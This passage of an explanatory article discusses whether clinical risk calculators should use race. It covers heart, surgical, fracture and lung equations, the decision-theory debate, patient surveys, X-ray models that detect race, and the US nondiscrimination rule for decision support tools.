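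In 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

The heart-risk calculators are harder to assess. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations replace a 2013 set with separate versions for Black and white adults. PREVENT omits race, adds kidney function, and lets doctors include a deprivation score for the patient's area. In 2024, Diao and colleagues projected that switching to PREVENT at the treatment thresholds then in use would reduce the number of US adults receiving or eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, by about 14.3 million. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

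Removing race explains only part of that fall, because the developers also used newer data and different features, and the older equations tended to overstate everyone's risk. The projection also assumed that the thresholds would stay the same. Guideline writers can lower the threshold when a new equation gives lower estimates, so a reviewer has to judge the equation and the threshold together.

### Two calculators that kept race

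According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, two professional societies refused to remove race from their calculators, one for thoracic surgery and one for fractures. Both argued that removing it would be unfair because the loss of accuracy would fall disproportionately on underserved groups.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' surgical calculator estimates the risk of death and complications. In an example that Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published in 2020, a low-risk white patient had an estimated 0.49% risk of dying after a coronary bypass. Changing the patient's race to Black raised the estimate to 0.59%. That is a relative increase of nearly 20%, or one extra predicted death per 1,000 operations. Vyas and colleagues feared that such estimates could steer Black patients away from surgery.

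The society also uses its models to compare hospitals. If Black patients arrive with more advanced disease that the records miss, a model without race will make hospitals that treat many of them look worse than they are. Those hospitals might then avoid high-risk patients. But if Black patients die more often because they get worse care, a model with race will make the hospitals responsible look better than they are. Using race can therefore be fair for advising a patient and unfair for grading a hospital, so each use of the calculator has to be judged separately.

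The FRAX calculator estimates the ten-year risk of a fracture caused by osteoporosis. Vyas and colleagues reported that the US version multiplies a woman's risk by 0.43 if she is Black, 0.50 if she is Asian and 0.53 if she is Hispanic. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research recommended change in 2024. Kanis and colleagues replied for the International Osteoporosis Foundation that race-specific models "are evidence-based and support equitable care".

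As with sex in predictions of violent crime, an equation that averages over the groups would put some women on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, so that some white women would miss a drug that would help them and some Black women would take one they do not need. These outcomes are errors only if the factor of 0.43 is correct. If doctors record a smaller share of Black women's fractures than of white women's, the factor is too low and the race-specific model leaves some Black women who need the drug untreated.

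### The argument over removing race

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas and colleagues made the best-known case for removing race from clinical calculators. They reviewed calculators from several specialties and argued that many of them may direct attention and resources towards white patients. They asked developers to show that the statistical evidence for a race adjustment is robust, that a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and that using it would reduce health inequities. They did not call for removing race everywhere.

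Manski replied in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2022) that removing race would harm patients of all races. The argument comes from decision theory. Suppose treating someone who would otherwise fall ill has a benefit b, and treating anyone has a cost c in side effects and inconvenience. For a patient with risk r, treatment is worthwhile if

b × r − c > 0, or r > c/b.

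The threshold is t = c/b. Leaving out race puts some patients on the wrong side of it, as with the fracture calculator. Accurate estimates that include race correct some of these errors. It does not matter why race predicts risk, so Manski considers the demand for a causal mechanism a mistake. This is the medical version of the general argument for giving a model the protected attribute.

Manski's reasoning is sound when a doctor wants the best for each patient and has an accurate target. It does not hold for the cost-based hospital algorithm, whose target was wrong. Knowing the mechanism also matters more than Manski allows, because a developer who does not know why race predicts an illness cannot tell whether the prediction will hold in another city or ten years later.

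In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) measured how much using race changes predictions and decisions. They took recommended models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that use race, and averaged race out to get versions without it. The new versions were badly calibrated within racial groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision either way.

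The remaining patients also had little to gain, because their risks were close to the threshold. The net benefit of treating a patient is b × (r − t). With a threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 12% loses only 0.02b if a race-free model estimates the risk at 9% and the doctor therefore doesn't treat them. Fifty such mistakes would add up to a loss of b, the benefit of treating one person who would otherwise have fallen ill. A patient with a risk of 30% would lose ten times as much as one with a risk of 12%, but a race-free model rarely puts such a patient below 10%.

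Coots and colleagues found that including race in a model may help more when a hospital has to ration care. Their averages cover the whole population, so a small group whose risk differs sharply from everyone else's could lose much more from removing race than the average suggests. A reviewer should check for such losses before removing race from a calculator like FRAX, with its factor of 0.43.

These results weaken both sides' strongest claims. Removing race from a screening model usually does less harm than the poor calibration of the model without race implies, so a society that worries about doctors treating race as biology can remove it with only modest harm. But it should not expect removal to reduce inequality much, since it leaves 95% of decisions unchanged. Were and colleagues accept that discarding race can sometimes do more harm than keeping it, and recommend including it only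 when it makes the model fairer and the developers understand what it represents.

A reviewer's first step is to find out what race is a proxy for. In the kidney equation, a second blood test replaced most of what race contributed. In the study of family history and colorectal cancer, race partly made up for incomplete records. If no better data are available, the reviewer can estimate how many decisions would change without race and how far those patients are from the decision threshold.

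### What patients accept

Patients seem more willing than specialists to have race in a calculator. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries in 2026, with roughly equal numbers from ten self-identified racial and ethnic groups. Of these adults, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor, but only 47.1% with a postal or ZIP code. If their doctor explained the reason for using race, 87.9% were comfortable with it. Only 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race and ethnicity in clinical decisions.

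For lung tests, 40.0% of respondents preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. But in a separate US survey of 66 lung specialists, 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% recommended race-averaged ones. In a nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults by Diao and colleagues, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race.

The low figure for postcodes is awkward for developers who replace race with deprivation, as PREVENT allows. The survey did not establish whether patients find a deprivation score more intrusive than race, even if it may be more relevant, or do not see how their address relates to their heart health.

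Comfort is also weak evidence that a calculator is fair, since few people know how a reference equation affects their own diagnosis. The respondents' complaints about categories are more useful to a developer. Between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves represented in the available options. A race-specific calculator has no correct answer for these patients, even if they are comfortable with the principle.

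### When the feature is an image

Reviewing a model's feature list works only if the reviewer can tell what each feature contains. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the only feature listed may be the image itself. AI models can recover a patient's race from X-rays, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite similar results for heart ultrasounds, although people can see no sign of race in the images.

None of the usual remedies works well here. To cap or coarsen a feature, the reviewer would have to know which part of the image reveals race, and dropping the image would mean giving up the model. Time order does not help because an X-ray combines bone structure, old injuries and current disease, and race may have influenced only some of these.

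Here too, the fact that a feature can serve as a proxy does not show that a model uses it as one. In one of the studies, Duffy and colleagues concluded that confounders mediate such predictions, meaning that the models partly pick up other characteristics that differ between the groups. A model that detects pneumonia might use the same characteristics for good medical reasons.

The reviewer therefore has to test the predictions. The simplest check is to compare missed diagnoses and false alarms between racial groups, using a diagnosis that does not depend on the same image, such as a biopsy or a later scan. If the model misses more disease in one group, the reviewer can look at whether image quality, scanner type or disease stage explains the difference. This check requires records of patients' race, so it is impossible if a hospital stops collecting them in order to be fair.

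### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (DLA Piper, 2024). HHS, the US health department, has told hospitals that the rule does not prescribe how to identify that risk.

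Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by race, age and disability.

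How actively it will do so is uncertain. Before the deadline, the American College of Radiology observed that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which left its intentions unclear.

In July 2026, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal 92.210. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and HHS or a court could read the two the same way. A hospital would then have less reason to fear a claim about a blind model with unequal effects.

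The July rule also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that uses race in a model to direct more help to Black patients may now find that choice harder to defend.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it covers FRAX, which uses race, and GLI-Global, which uses age and sex. A model that receives only a chest X-ray has no input that directly measures a protected attribute, so a hospital could argue that it need not identify the model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but nobody would have had a duty to check for discrimination beforehand. DLA Piper points out that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in medical AI. A hospital that wants to find such bias should still include image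 models on its list and compare their errors across groups.
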